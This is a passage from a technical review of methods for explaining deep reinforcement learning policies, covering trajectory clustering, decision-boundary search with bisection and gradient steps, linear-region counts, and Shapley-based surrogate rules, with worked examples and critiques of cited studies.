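$$p_i = \frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}$$

Suppose three segments lie close together and a fourth is far away. The entropy is 2 bits both when $\epsilon$ is so small that each segment has only itself as a neighbour and when it is so large that each has all four. An intermediate value gives neighbour counts of 3, 3, 3 and 1 and a lower entropy of 1.90 bits, so the rule selects it.

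But the rule favours values of $\epsilon$ that make the neighbour counts uneven, and these may not be the values that best separate the clusters. With two tight groups of three segments each, the $\epsilon$ that separates them perfectly gives every segment three neighbours, counting itself. The entropy is then 2.58 bits, the highest possible for six segments. Lee and colleagues treat the rule as a starting point and recommend trying nearby values and inspecting the results. In their data on 570 hurricanes, an $\epsilon$ of 25 gave nine clusters, 30 gave seven and 35 gave three.

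"Trajectory Clustering: A Partition-and-Group Framework" sets *MinLns* to one to three more than the average number of neighbours. Remman and Lekkas instead rounded the average up, which gives a slightly lower threshold and tends to produce larger clusters.

Even so, much of their data counted as noise. They assigned each noise segment to the cluster whose $n$ nearest segments were closest to it on average, and repeated this until the clusters stopped changing. Every part of every path then had a cluster, which makes the plot easier to read. But a rare piece of behaviour, unlike anything else the agent does, gets the label of some common behaviour. An analyst looking for faults would want to see those pieces separately. Remman and Lekkas list this step as one to refine.

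### Seventeen clusters or forty-two

Remman and Lekkas ran TRACLUS once on the full 64-dimensional vectors and once on the 13 PaCMAP coordinates, then coloured each stretch of path on a plot of position against velocity.

The full vectors gave 17 clusters with clear borders, but many contained several kinds of behaviour. In one cluster, the car was either moving right while accelerating in either direction, or moving left while accelerating left. The PaCMAP coordinates gave 42 clusters, which kept many of the same borders and divided the behaviour more finely. Remman and Lekkas suggest that PaCMAP puts the data into a form that suits TRACLUS better, and leave explaining why to later work.

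The comparison doesn't establish that advantage, because smaller clusters almost always contain less variety, and a cluster with only one segment contains none. It would be fairer to adjust $\epsilon$ until both versions had the same number of clusters, then measure how often segments in the same cluster shared a direction of travel and a direction of thrust.

Without PaCMAP, Remman and Lekkas treat mixed clusters as a weakness of the clustering. With PaCMAP, at least one large cluster still seemed mixed, and they attribute this instead to poor behaviour by the policy in that region. They may be right, but the same explanation could apply to some of the 17 clusters.

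### Two weak spots near the energy limit

They then examined the region where the car has barely enough energy to reach the goal without backing up. A single poor action there can force a detour over the left-hand hill. They discussed four episodes, T1 to T4, that begin in or near this region.

T2 and T4 start in the same cluster, where the car accelerates right, apparently to climb straight to the goal. T4 then enters another cluster, accelerates left and turns back. Remman and Lekkas concluded that the policy had chosen the wrong direction at first in T4 and should have gone left at once.

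T1 and T3 start in a cluster where the car is switching its direction of thrust. In T1 the car then climbs directly to the goal, while in T3 it first backs up the left-hand hill. Remman and Lekkas considered the switching in T1 a waste of time and proposed accelerating to the right from the start.

To test each idea, they replaced the opening actions and let the policy do the rest.

| Episode | Starting position and velocity | Replacement | Reward | Steps |
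|---|---|---|---|---|
| T4 | −0.35, 0.028 | Full left for one step | 17 → 22 | 84 → 79 |
| T1 | −0.7, 0 | Full right for three steps | 37 → 41 | 64 → 60 |

The rules of motion support the diagnosis of T4. With full thrust to the right, the hardest point to pass is at $x = 0.309$, where the engine and the slope balance. Treating time as continuous, the starting velocity $v_0$ needed to get there from $x_0$ satisfies

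$$\tfrac{1}{2}v_0^2 = \tfrac{0.0025}{3}\bigl(\sin(3 \times 0.309) - \sin 3x_0\bigr) - 0.0015\,(0.309 - x_0)$$

For $x_0 = -0.35$ this gives a velocity of about 0.0283. T4 starts at 0.028, slightly too slow for a direct climb, so the push to the right is wasted.

T1 is on the other side of the limit. In a simulation starting at −0.7, full thrust to the right at every step brings the car to the goal in 53 steps, for a reward of 48. The replacement was an improvement, but the episode still took seven steps more than this simple rule, which needs no clusters. Some of the policy's losses therefore came after its first three actions.

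### How far the evidence goes

The changed rewards show that the policy was suboptimal in two episodes. They are weaker evidence that the clusters mark regions where it is suboptimal, because Remman and Lekkas report each change from only one starting state. Going left first suits T4, but it could slow another episode that starts in the same cluster with enough energy to climb directly. Both starting states also lie outside the usual range, so the effect on the policy's ordinary performance is unknown.

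Finding the faults also took knowledge of the task, because the clusters didn't show which behaviour was poor or what the agent should do instead. Remman and Lekkas acknowledge that, in an environment this simple, someone who knew the task could have found the faults by watching the agent. They present the clusters as a convenient supplement to that knowledge.

The study used one policy and judged its clusters by eye. Several comparisons would help to show what each part of the method contributes.

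| Comparison | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| TRACLUS on position and velocity alone | Do the activations add anything to the state? |
| The same layer in an untrained network | Did training shape the clusters? |
| 13 PCA coordinates in place of PaCMAP's | Does PaCMAP help, or just having fewer dimensions? |
| Policies from several training runs | Do the same modes appear each time? |
| The changed actions from many new starts in each cluster | Does the fault belong to the whole cluster? |

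The most important comparison here is with clustering position and velocity directly, because with only two state variables, that might produce much the same picture without using the network. To test practical value, researchers could give one group of people the coloured plot and another the plain paths, then compare how many faults each group finds and how many of their proposed changes raise the reward.

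### Harder tasks

Remman and Lekkas returned to latent behaviour modes in a 2024 paper with Kristiansen, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Behavioral Mode Switching Using Optimal Control*. They studied a spacecraft that has to land on a pad, using PaCMAP maps without TRACLUS. They took a failed episode, found a successful one that began nearby in latent space, and chose a point on the successful path as a target. A planning program with a model of the lander's physics then searched for actions that would bring the lander's latent representation close to the target.

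In one failed episode, the policy never fired the main engine and the lander crashed. The planned actions fired it, and the reward rose from −115 to 241. In another, the lander hovered without landing while its representation cycled through four regions of the map. The planned actions raised the reward from −58 to 228. The method also turned successes into failures, lowering rewards from 245 to −116 and from 233 to −79.

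These effects are much larger than those in Mountain Car, but they don't show that the latent target was necessary. The planner moved the lander rather than changing the network's activations directly, and a state whose representation is similar to that of a safe descent is probably physically safe too, with the craft upright and slow. Planning towards the target's physical position and speed instead would show whether the latent space contributed anything. NTNU's *Sindre Benjamin Remman* page lists later work by Remman and Lekkas on robots that navigate with laser sensors, but trajectory clustering doesn't appear in any of the titles.

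In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) clustered stretches of path from harder environments than Mountain Car. They trained a separate network to compress sequences of states and actions into a limited set of codes, then linked the codes in a graph and divided it into behaviours, such as preparing to jump in HalfCheetah or refilling oxygen in Seaquest. These clusters describe the recorded behaviour rather than the agent's hidden layer. The printed formula for the graph's links adds the squared distance between codes, which would strengthen links between dissimilar codes, although the stated aim is the opposite.

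In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) cut the paths of simulated robots into overlapping pieces of 20 steps, averaged the policy's final-layer activations over each piece and clustered the averages. To measure each cluster's influence, they trained one new policy on all the pieces and others that each left out one cluster. If leaving out long leaps made the robot slower but saved energy, that would suggest that leaping makes the robot faster but uses more energy. This method goes further than judging a plot by eye, but it tests policies that imitate the original, not the original itself. Leaving out an equal number of random pieces would show how much of the change comes from having less data.

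A readable list of modes may also be harder to get for complex robots. *Learning from the Test* (2026) clustered whole paths from starting states that made agents fail. This produced three or four patterns in Mountain Car, but hundreds in environments such as Walker2D, even at the loosest of three thresholds.

Naming clusters by eye also becomes less reliable. In Seaquest, the reproducibility study *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024) found a strong link between one cluster and refilling oxygen, but couldn't clearly match the other behaviours that the original researchers had named. A better check is to compare clusters with events that weren't used to form them. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) did this after grouping an agent's movements by turning angle and step size alone. One group often coincided with the presence of a predator, and another tended to occur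 near food and included more eating.

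## Locating decision boundaries

An agent's decision boundary is the set of states or latent representations where two actions tie as its most preferred. Clusters group situations in which the agent behaves alike, but their edges need not match this boundary. Analysts can use a state's distance from the boundary to work out how large a change would make the agent act differently.

### Ties in the last hidden layer

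The final linear layer gives action $a$ the score $z_a = w_a \cdot h + b_a$, where $w_a$ is the action's row of the weight matrix $W$. Two actions $a$ and $b$ tie when

$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot h + (b_a - b_b) = 0$$

This is a single linear equation in $h$, so its solutions form a hyperplane. With two hidden units the hyperplane is a line, with three a plane, and with 256 a flat 255-dimensional set.

The vector $w_a - w_b$ is perpendicular to the hyperplane, so the shortest route to a tie runs along it. Moving $h$ a distance $t$ in that direction changes the difference between the two scores by $t\,\lVert w_a - w_b\rVert$. A tie requires a change of $\lvert z_a - z_b\rvert$, so the distance is

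$$d_{ab} = \frac{\lvert z_a - z_b\rvert}{\lVert w_a - w_b\rVert}$$

With more than two actions, the analyst calculates this distance from the preferred action to each competitor and takes the smallest. The nearest boundary may not be the one with the runner-up. Suppose three actions have logits of 3, 2 and 1, and the weight difference between the top action and the runner-up has length 1, while that between the top action and the lowest-scoring action has length 4. Dividing the logit gaps by these lengths gives distances of 1 and 0.5, so the boundary with the lowest-scoring action is nearer.

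### The toy policy's boundary

In the toy policy, the weight difference between *left* and *stay* is (2, −1), with length $\sqrt 5 \approx 2.236$. The two actions tie on the line $h_2 = 2h_1$. This line is a decision boundary only where $h_1 > 0$, because *right* scores higher than both actions on the other half.

| Step | $h$ | Logit of left minus logit of stay | Distance to the boundary | Preferred action |
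|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 0.447 | Left |
| 2 | (0.8, 1.1) | 0.5 | 0.224 | Left |
| 3 | (0.5, 1.3) | −0.3 | 0.134 | Stay |

Between steps 2 and 3 the difference falls by 0.8, from 0.5 to −0.3. A straight line between the two representations therefore crosses the boundary 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, of the way along, at (0.6125, 1.225), although the agent moves from one representation to the next without passing through this point.

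The toy agent moves almost directly towards the boundary. Its first move is 0.224 long and brings it 0.224 closer. Its second move is 0.361 long, with a component of 0.358 perpendicular to the boundary.

Doubling the weight matrix raises the policy's confidence but doesn't change the distance to the boundary, because the numerator and denominator of the distance formula both double. The distance is therefore unaffected by the differences in scale that make confidence scores hard to compare.

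The distance to the boundary still depends on the scale of $h$, as the length of a latent path does. Dividing by a typical step length removes this effect. At step 1, the distance to the boundary is twice the length of the agent's next step, whichever scale the network uses.

### Why boundaries bend in observation space

The boundary is flat in the last hidden layer because a linear function turns $h$ into scores. The earlier layers are nonlinear, so the same boundary is usually curved in observation space.

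A small invented network shows how. It has two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and two hidden units, $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, y)$. It chooses between braking and coasting:

$$z_{\text{brake}} = h_2, \qquad z_{\text{coast}} = 1 + 2h_1$$

In the hidden layer, the boundary is the straight line $h_2 = 1 + 2h_1$. In terms of the inputs, it is $y = 1$ when $x$ is negative and $y = 1 + 2x$ when $x$ is positive. It bends at $x = 0$, where the first hidden unit switches on. The boundary of a large ReLU network is also made of flat pieces, but it can have so many bends that it looks like a smooth curve.

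The distance formula works only for a flat boundary, so it doesn't give the distance in observation space. The analyst has to search for the boundary there instead.

### Bisection

Bisection starts with two observations that lead to different actions. The analyst checks the action at their midpoint, moves the endpoint with the same action to the midpoint, and repeats.

The invented network brakes at (1, 5) and coasts at (1, 0). At the midpoint, (1, 2.5), it coasts, so a boundary lies between $y = 2.5$ and $y = 5$. It brakes at the next two midpoints, 3.75 and 3.125, which narrows the range to between 2.5 and 3.125. The true boundary is at 3. Every check halves the range, so ten checks make it 1,024 times smaller.

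Bisection requires only the agent's actions, not its weights or scores. But if the line between the two starting observations crosses three boundaries, bisection finds only one of them. It also can't start from two observations where the agent takes the same action, even if the agent would act differently somewhere between them.

Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, tested a boundary search on policies over a two-dimensional square. The search first looks for places where the action changes and then bisects. With a nominal budget of 1,000 queries, a policy rebuilt from the boundaries disagreed with the original in 0.5% of states, compared with 11.9% for a policy rebuilt from random queries. With 100,000 queries, the figures were 0.004% and 0.8%.

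These conditions were favourable because Pokou generated the test policies from smooth, ordered boundaries, and the search exploited that order. Errors were several orders of magnitude larger on fragmented policies, such as checkerboards. A trained network's boundaries could resemble either kind.

### Gradient steps

An analyst with access to the network's weights can follow the gradient, which shows how the scores respond to a small change in each input. Let $f(x)$ be the score of one action minus the score of another at observation $x$. If $f$ were linear, the shortest change that produced a tie would be

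$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert \nabla f(x)\rVert^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) turned this formula into an iterative boundary search on image classifiers. The search takes the step, recalculates the gradient and repeats until the predicted class changes. With several classes, each step moves towards whichever boundary appears nearest. The search then enlarges the total change slightly, because landing exactly on the boundary would not change the class. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives 1.02 as an example multiplier.

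At (0.5, 0.2), the invented network coasts because the braking score is 1.8 below the coasting score. The gradient of the braking score minus the coasting score is (−2, 1), so the first step leads to (−0.22, 0.56). The first hidden unit is off there, which changes the gradient to (0, 1). The braking score is still 0.44 below the coasting score, and a second step reaches the boundary at (−0.22, 1).

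The search doesn't always find the nearest boundary point. From (−0.5, 3), it goes straight down to (−0.5, 1), a distance of 2. The sloping part of the boundary passes through (0.7, 2.4), which is 1.34 away. The gradient doesn't reflect this part because the first hidden unit is off at the starting point and small changes leave it off. The distance found by the search is therefore an upper limit on the distance to the boundary.

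It can still be a fairly tight limit. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, DeepFool needed smaller changes than two other methods, including the widely used fast gradient sign method.

When an agent's inputs have different units, such as metres and metres per second, the distance to a decision boundary also depends on those units. Dividing each input by its usual variation in the rollouts is a reasonable way to correct for this. A short distance is not a fault by itself, because the action on the other side of the boundary may be better or worse than the current one.

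### A grid over a slice

With only two inputs, an analyst can calculate the preferred action at every point of a grid and colour the points by action. For an agent with more inputs, three observations $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ define a flat slice through the observation space:

$$o(\alpha, \beta) = o_1 + \alpha(o_2 - o_1) + \beta(o_3 - o_1)$$

The grid then covers different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) used a grid of 300 by 300 points to draw the internal structure of a policy with two inputs. This takes 90,000 evaluations, which is easy for a small network. For slices through the HalfCheetah robot's 17-dimensional input space, they calculated the exact borders instead, because a grid can miss small regions.

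| Method | What it needs | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | Two observations with different actions | One crossing on the line between them | Other crossings, and nearer boundaries away from the line |
| Gradient steps | The network's gradients | A boundary point near one observation | A nearer point beyond a bend |
| Grid over a slice | Three observations and many evaluations | The larger action regions in the slice | Small regions, and everything outside the slice |

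### Boundary points that no episode reaches

A boundary point may be a state the agent can never encounter. The midpoint between two Breakout screens, for example, usually shows two faint balls. The network still computes scores for this image, so bisection may stop at a screen the game can't produce. Gradient steps have the same problem because they can change any pixel, whether or not the result looks like a real game screen.

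Points in latent space may be impossible too. A ReLU layer never outputs a negative number, but the nearest point on a hyperplane may have negative components. In the Mountain Car policy, all possible values of $h$ lie on a two-dimensional sheet, and the nearest point on the hyperplane is usually off that sheet. The formula then understates how far $h$ must move before the action changes.

A safer search varies the simulator's state. In Mountain Car, the analyst can hold the position at −0.35 and bisect on the velocity to find where the policy's thrust changes direction. In Breakout, the analyst can move the ball in the emulator and render new frames, including the earlier ones in the stack. Every point in such a search is a valid game state, but the agent might never reach it on its own, so the analyst can use rollouts to check whether it comes close.

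Another option is to find the nearest recorded state in which the agent preferred a different action, so that both states are real. If the network's scores vary continuously, the line between the two states must cross a decision boundary, so the distance between them is an upper limit on the distance to the nearest boundary.

Impossible game states can still matter for an agent that uses a camera, because dirt or electronic noise can produce images that a clean simulator would not. The analyst should decide in advance which changes are plausible and search among those.

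### Boundaries for continuous actions

SAC and TD3 agents output continuous motor commands rather than choosing from a list of actions that could tie. These commands usually change gradually as the state changes, so the analyst has to choose what counts as a boundary.

| Possible boundary | Where it lies | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Change of direction | The command passes through zero | Going from −0.01 to 0.01 may have almost no effect |
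| Saturation | The command comes within, say, 5% of its limit | The 5% is arbitrary |
| Bins | The command moves from one interval to the next | Most intervals differ very little from their neighbours |
| Rapid change | A small change of state alters the command by more than a set amount | The result depends on the units and the threshold |
| Change of formula | A hidden ReLU unit switches on or off | The command itself doesn't jump |

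A change of direction is a natural way to define a decision boundary in Mountain Car, where the car has to time its pushes left and right. For a robot arm, the point at which the gripper starts to close may be more useful. If a SAC agent samples its actions, the definition also has to be based on the mean action or on a probability. For example, the boundary could be the states where the agent is equally likely to push left or right.

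### Borders between linear regions

The last row of the table describes the border between linear regions, which is easy to confuse with a decision boundary. An observation's activation pattern lists each hidden ReLU unit as 1 if its weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Observations with the same pattern form a linear region, in which a single affine function turns the inputs into scores or motor commands.

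The braking network has two hidden units and four regions, one for each combination of signs of $x$ and $y$. The borders of these regions differ from the boundary between braking and coasting.

| Move | Activation pattern | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 4) to (0.5, 4) | Changes from (0, 1) to (1, 1) | Brake throughout |
| (1, 4) to (1, 2) | (1, 1) throughout | Changes from brake to coast |

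A decision boundary is flat inside each linear region and can bend only at the region's border. But the activation patterns that define these regions depend only on the hidden layers, so replacing the output weights could move every decision boundary without moving any region's border.

Cohan and colleagues developed an exact way to count the region borders along an agent's path. They join successive states with straight segments:

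$$s(u) = (1-u)\,s_{k-1} + u\,s_k, \qquad 0 \le u \le 1$$

Along a segment, the weighted sum of each unit in the first hidden layer is linear in $u$, so it changes sign at most once. On the segment from (−1, 2) to (1, −1), the braking network's first unit switches on at $u = 0.5$ and its second switches off at $u = 0.67$. The segment therefore crosses two borders and passes through three regions.

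In a deeper network, the same calculation continues layer by layer. The second layer's weighted sums follow a different linear formula on each of the three pieces, so each unit in that layer can split each piece once more. The final count includes regions that the agent jumps over between one state and the next.

### Where policy complexity lies

Small regions let a network adjust its commands finely from one state to the next. Cohan and colleagues therefore tested whether training increases the density of regions in the parts of the state space that a policy often visits.

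The researchers trained PPO agents on four simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer. The policy networks came in 18 sizes, with 32 to 192 hidden units in one to four layers. They trained each agent for two million steps and repeated every experiment with five random seeds.

Both the network and the agent's path change during training. To isolate the change in the network, researchers took a path from the finished policy and counted the borders that earlier versions of the network had along it. The count rose gradually during training, by about 50% in total.

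They also followed each version of the agent along its own path. The number of crossings grew there too, but so did the length of the path. To compare paths and networks of different sizes, they used the density

$$\rho = \frac{R_T}{N L}$$

where $R_T$ is the number of crossings, $N$ is the number of hidden units and $L$ is the length of the path in the input space. On the four robots, this density fell during training. By the end, it was in the same range as the density along paths of random actions. The regions around skilled movement were therefore not much smaller than those elsewhere.

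Cohan and colleagues conclude that a policy's complexity does not come mainly from a large increase in the number of regions around its path. Training seems to work more by adjusting the functions the network already computes in those regions. This result fits the geometry of the output layer, where changing the weights can completely change behaviour without adding any regions.

However, a count of regions is a limited measure of complexity because it does not reflect how much the formulas of neighbouring regions differ. A 50% rise in the count could accompany a small or a large change in what the network does.

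The study's other experiments suggest that the number of crossings also depends on how a network learned. Networks that learned by imitating the trained HalfCheetah agents had far fewer crossings and no general increase during training, even though the researchers chose the settings to produce similar returns. They also started from different weights, which could explain part of the gap. With SAC, the density began high, dropped quickly and then rose as it had with PPO. A lunar lander, which doesn't move in cycles, also showed a gradual rise in crossings along its final path.

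All of these agents have continuous actions, so none of the borders along their paths is a tie between two actions. The 50% figure can't be used to estimate how many decision boundaries an Atari agent would have along its path.

### The theory of boundaries in structured problems

A trained network's boundaries show where its own preferences change, which may not be where the best action changes. Pokou's theory concerns the second kind of boundary. For two actions $a$ and $b$, it uses the difference between their optimal action values:

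$$\Delta_{ab}(s) = Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b)$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and then acting optimally. If these values vary continuously with the state, a boundary between $a$ and $b$ can lie only where $\Delta_{ab}(s) = 0$. Some states in this zero set may not be on a boundary, because a third action can be better than both. In the toy policy, for example, the action "right" is better than both tied actions on half of the tie line.

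Suppose a service has to decide whether to admit a new customer, and admitting is better than refusing by $6.5 - q$ when $q$ people are waiting. The best policy admits the customer when up to six people are waiting. Any other formula that is positive up to six and negative from seven onward gives the same policy, however complicated the formula is, so the policy can be much simpler than the values that determine it.

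Pokou applies this idea to structured problems, where states and actions have a natural order and the best action changes at thresholds. For example, a warehouse with five possible order sizes would have at most four boundaries between successive sizes, however many stock levels it can have.

The printed conditions for this threshold result are too strong. One requires that the advantage of a higher action over a lower one never shrinks as the state rises, and another requires that it never grows. Together they force the advantage to stay constant, so the best action could never change as the state rises. The standard argument needs only the first condition, and dropping the second fixes the result.

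To reconstruct a policy, the analyst has to record both its boundaries and the action it takes in each region. Pokou states that the boundaries alone are enough, but a policy that brakes above a line and coasts below it has the same boundary as one that does the reverse.

Another of Pokou's theorems shows that if every estimated value is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, the estimated best action can be wrong only where the true action gap is at most $2\varepsilon$. This is because an error can lower the best action's value by at most $\varepsilon$ and raise another action's by at most $\varepsilon$. With errors of up to 0.2, the estimated best action is correct in a state with a gap of 0.5 but could be wrong in a state with a gap of 0.3.

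### A benchmark with exact answers

Pokou (2026), in *Low-Complexity Policy Tessellations in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, tested the approach on seven problems about ordering stock and four about admitting arrivals to a queue, all small enough to solve exactly. The boundary-based methods were classifiers that learned the best action from labelled states. Three value-based methods learned Q-values and chose the action with the highest one.

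| Method | Wrong action, stock problems | Wrong action, queue problems |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| Neural network | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Neural network that emphasises near-ties | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| Nearest labelled states | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Fitted Q iteration | 21.0% | 12.5% |
| Double Q-learning | 62.4% | 12.5% |
| Tabular Q-learning | 61.2% | 13.2% |

The comparison favours the classifiers because they learned from the exact optimal actions, which an agent learning by trial and error doesn't have. The stock problems also have only 825 states, while the largest training samples had 6,400 entries, so a method that mostly memorised the answers would do well. Pokou does not claim that boundary-based methods are better in general.

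The location of the errors is more informative. The boundary-based methods made errors mostly in states where the true action gap was small, whereas the value-based methods also made many errors where it was larger. A classifier that slightly misplaces a boundary makes its mistakes in the narrow strip between the true boundary and its own, where the best actions have nearly equal values if values change smoothly.

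### What an error near a boundary costs

The cost of a policy's errors depends on how often it makes them and how much each one loses. Pokou writes the total loss as

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\bigl[V^*(s) - Q^*(s, \pi(s))\bigr]$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected return, $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $d$ is the discounted share of time that $\pi$ spends in each state. With only two actions, the term in brackets is zero when the policy is right and equals the true action gap when it is wrong.

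Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and the policy chooses the wrong one of two actions in 2% of its discounted visits. If the true gap in value between the actions is 0.1 in those states, the total loss is 20 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.04. If the gap is 5, the loss is 2, which is 50 times as large for the same error rate.

In the stock problems, the network that emphasised near-ties chose the wrong action less often than the ordinary network, but its average value loss was 0.010, compared with 0.008. The difference in value loss is within the variation between runs, so making fewer errors produced no clear benefit.

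With three or more actions, an error near a boundary can still cause a large loss of value. If the true values are 10, 9.9 and 0, the action gap is only 0.1, but an agent that takes the worst action loses 10. The loss is small only if the agent mistakenly takes the second-best action.

All of this concerns the true gap, but a trained network only estimates it. If each of its Q-values can be wrong by up to 2, a learned gap of 0.1 means the true gap could be anywhere from −3.9 to 4.1. The learned gap may be small because the choice hardly matters, or because the network hasn't learned that one of the actions is dangerous.

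A PPO agent's logits are even less informative about how much return the agent would lose by choosing the worse action, because they aren't in units of return. Two equal logits mean that the agent is equally likely to choose either action, but one action may still be better than the other.

The analyst can measure how much the choice matters by running the simulator test for critical states, but forcing each of the two tied actions instead of a random one. A small difference in average return suggests that the tie is harmless for this agent. It doesn't prove that the true gap is small, because an agent that plays badly afterwards may lose the advantage of the better action.

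### Unstable directions near boundaries

A search from one state finds a change that would alter the action there. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for directions of change that many states have in common. The method turns an agent's Q-values into probabilities with a softmax and finds the gradient $g_i$ along which the preferred action in state $i$ loses probability fastest. It then combines the gradients from $n$ states in a matrix:

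$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\, g_i^\top$$

The eigenvector of $M$ with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which the states are most sensitive overall. If three states have gradients of (3, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1), this direction is horizontal. The first two gradients have opposite signs but don't cancel, because the calculation squares them.

States near a boundary have the most influence on the result. With two actions and a temperature of 1, each gradient is proportional to the probability of the less preferred action. That probability is 0.5 at a tie and 0.0067 when the preferred action leads by 5, so for the same underlying slope, the gradient is about 75 times as large at the tie. The temperature and the scale of rewards therefore affect which states influence the result most.

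Korkmaz applied the method to Atari agents. The direction has one number per pixel, so it can be drawn as an image. In Pong, the image emphasised the area where the agent's paddle moves. Blurring or rotating the screens changed the pattern, as did small alterations designed to mislead the agent. The pattern also varied between runs with unaltered screens. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between two such runs was 0.99 in Freeway but 0.49 in Pong, so a comparison needs unaltered runs as a baseline.

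*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2021) finds that sensitive directions are also correlated between games, and argues that agents in different games learn some of the same fragile features. Shared network designs and image processing could also contribute to the correlation, and untrained networks would be a useful control.

The 2024 study also examined agents trained to be robust. Their training includes a penalty when a small change to the observation could make a different action score higher. These agents still had shared sensitive directions, but the directions were concentrated in smaller and different parts of the screen than in ordinary agents.

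In RoadRunner and Freeway, the robust agents' sensitivity also varied much more from state to state. The plots show larger jumps, but they use standardised gradients, so they don't establish that these agents were more sensitive overall. An agent could be steadier in most states and still have a few in which a small change alters its action. An average over all states would hide those few, so a test of robust training should also report the most sensitive states.

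## Describing decision boundaries with readable rules

Bisection and gradient steps find single points on a decision boundary. A readable rule describes a stretch of the boundary in terms of the state, such as "fire the main engine if the lander is falling faster than 0.16". The exact boundary is a formula in hundreds of unnamed hidden activations. Analysts therefore fit a surrogate model to imitate the agent's choices from state features, then use the surrogate's boundaries to describe the agent's. Yasui and colleagues' additive models of a running robot were also surrogates, but they imitated motor commands.

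Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, introduced a method of this kind, later called SILVER. It uses Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributes to a decision, to choose the states used to fit the surrogate. They argue that Shapley values on their own explain only one state at a time and don't let people predict what the agent will do in other states.

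### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. For a policy, the members are the features of the state and the earnings are the policy's output, such as the probability of firing the main engine. Let $v(C)$ be the policy's average output over states that match the current one in the set of features $C$. With $n$ features, the value of feature $i$ is

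$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{\lvert C\rvert!\,(n-\lvert C\rvert-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The bracket is the change in the average output when feature $i$ joins the features in $C$. The weights average this change over every order in which the features could join.

Suppose a lander has two features, speed and angle, and these are the average probabilities of firing the main engine:

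| Features that match the current state | Average probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 |
| Speed | 0.7 |
| Angle | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Speed adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes after angle, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. Angle adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes after speed, so its value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.6, which is the difference between the output in this state and the overall average output.

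The number of feature sets doubles with every extra feature, so 16 features have 65,536 sets. Saulières explains that SHAP, the usual software method, saves time by sampling only some of them.

### SILVER with the agent's own labels

Li and colleagues tested their method on two simple control tasks, CartPole and Mountain Car. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extended it to Atari games with many actions. The extended method has six steps.

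1. Run the agent for 1,000 episodes and use a convolutional network to turn each stack of frames into 16 features.
2. Compute the 16 Shapley values in each state, which form a Shapley vector $\Phi_s$.
3. Group the vectors with K-means into as many clusters as the game has actions.
4. For each pair of clusters, find the recorded vector that comes closest to being equally far from both centres.
5. Look up the state that produced this vector and ask the agent which action it takes there.
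6. Fit a decision tree, a linear regression or a logistic regression to these states and actions.

If $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the centres of two clusters, step 4 selects

$$X_{ij} = \arg\min_{\Phi_s}\Bigl|\,\lVert \Phi_s-\mu_i\rVert^2 - \lVert \Phi_s-\mu_j\rVert^2\Bigr|$$

The paper's algorithm listing includes the absolute value, but the formula in the main text omits it and would instead pick the vector furthest on one cluster's side.

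Step 5 is new. The original SILVER inferred actions from distances between clusters, which can go wrong with three or more actions. Suppose three cluster centres lie at 0, 2 and 4 on a line. The midpoint between the outer two is 2, which is also the centre of the middle cluster. If we used only the distances to the outer centres, we would label this point a tie between the outer two actions, but the agent probably takes the middle one. Querying the agent for its action at that point gives the right label.

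However, even with the right label, the point is still in the middle of a cluster, possibly far from any change of action, and the surrogate is still trained on it as a boundary point. K-means also doesn't use the agent's actions, so a cluster need not correspond to an action. The worked logistic example for one agent lists scores for only four of the game's nine actions, which suggests that several clusters didn't correspond to a distinct action.

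Qian and colleagues applied the method to DQN, PPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C) agents. Like PPO, A2C trains a policy together with a value estimate. MsPacman has nine actions, so there were 36 pairs of clusters and 36 boundary points. RoadRunner has 18 actions, so there were 153 of each.

Trees generally earned the most reward of the three kinds of surrogate, and linear regression the least. The tree for the PPO agent in MsPacman slightly outscored the agent itself, which is surprising for a rule fitted to 36 states. This may be stronger evidence that a simple policy can succeed at the game than that the tree describes the agent's boundaries.

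The researchers also measured fidelity, the share of states in which the surrogate and the agent choose the same action:

$$F = \frac{1}{\lvert S\rvert}\sum_{s\in S}\mathbb{1}\{\hat\pi(s)=\pi(s)\}$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the surrogate. In MsPacman, the logistic surrogate for PPO had a fidelity of 82.9% but performed poorly. In RoadRunner, the tree for DQN had a fidelity of only 54.7% but outscored the agent. Qian and colleagues conclude that fidelity measures agreement with the agent, not success at the task.

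### What ReShap changes

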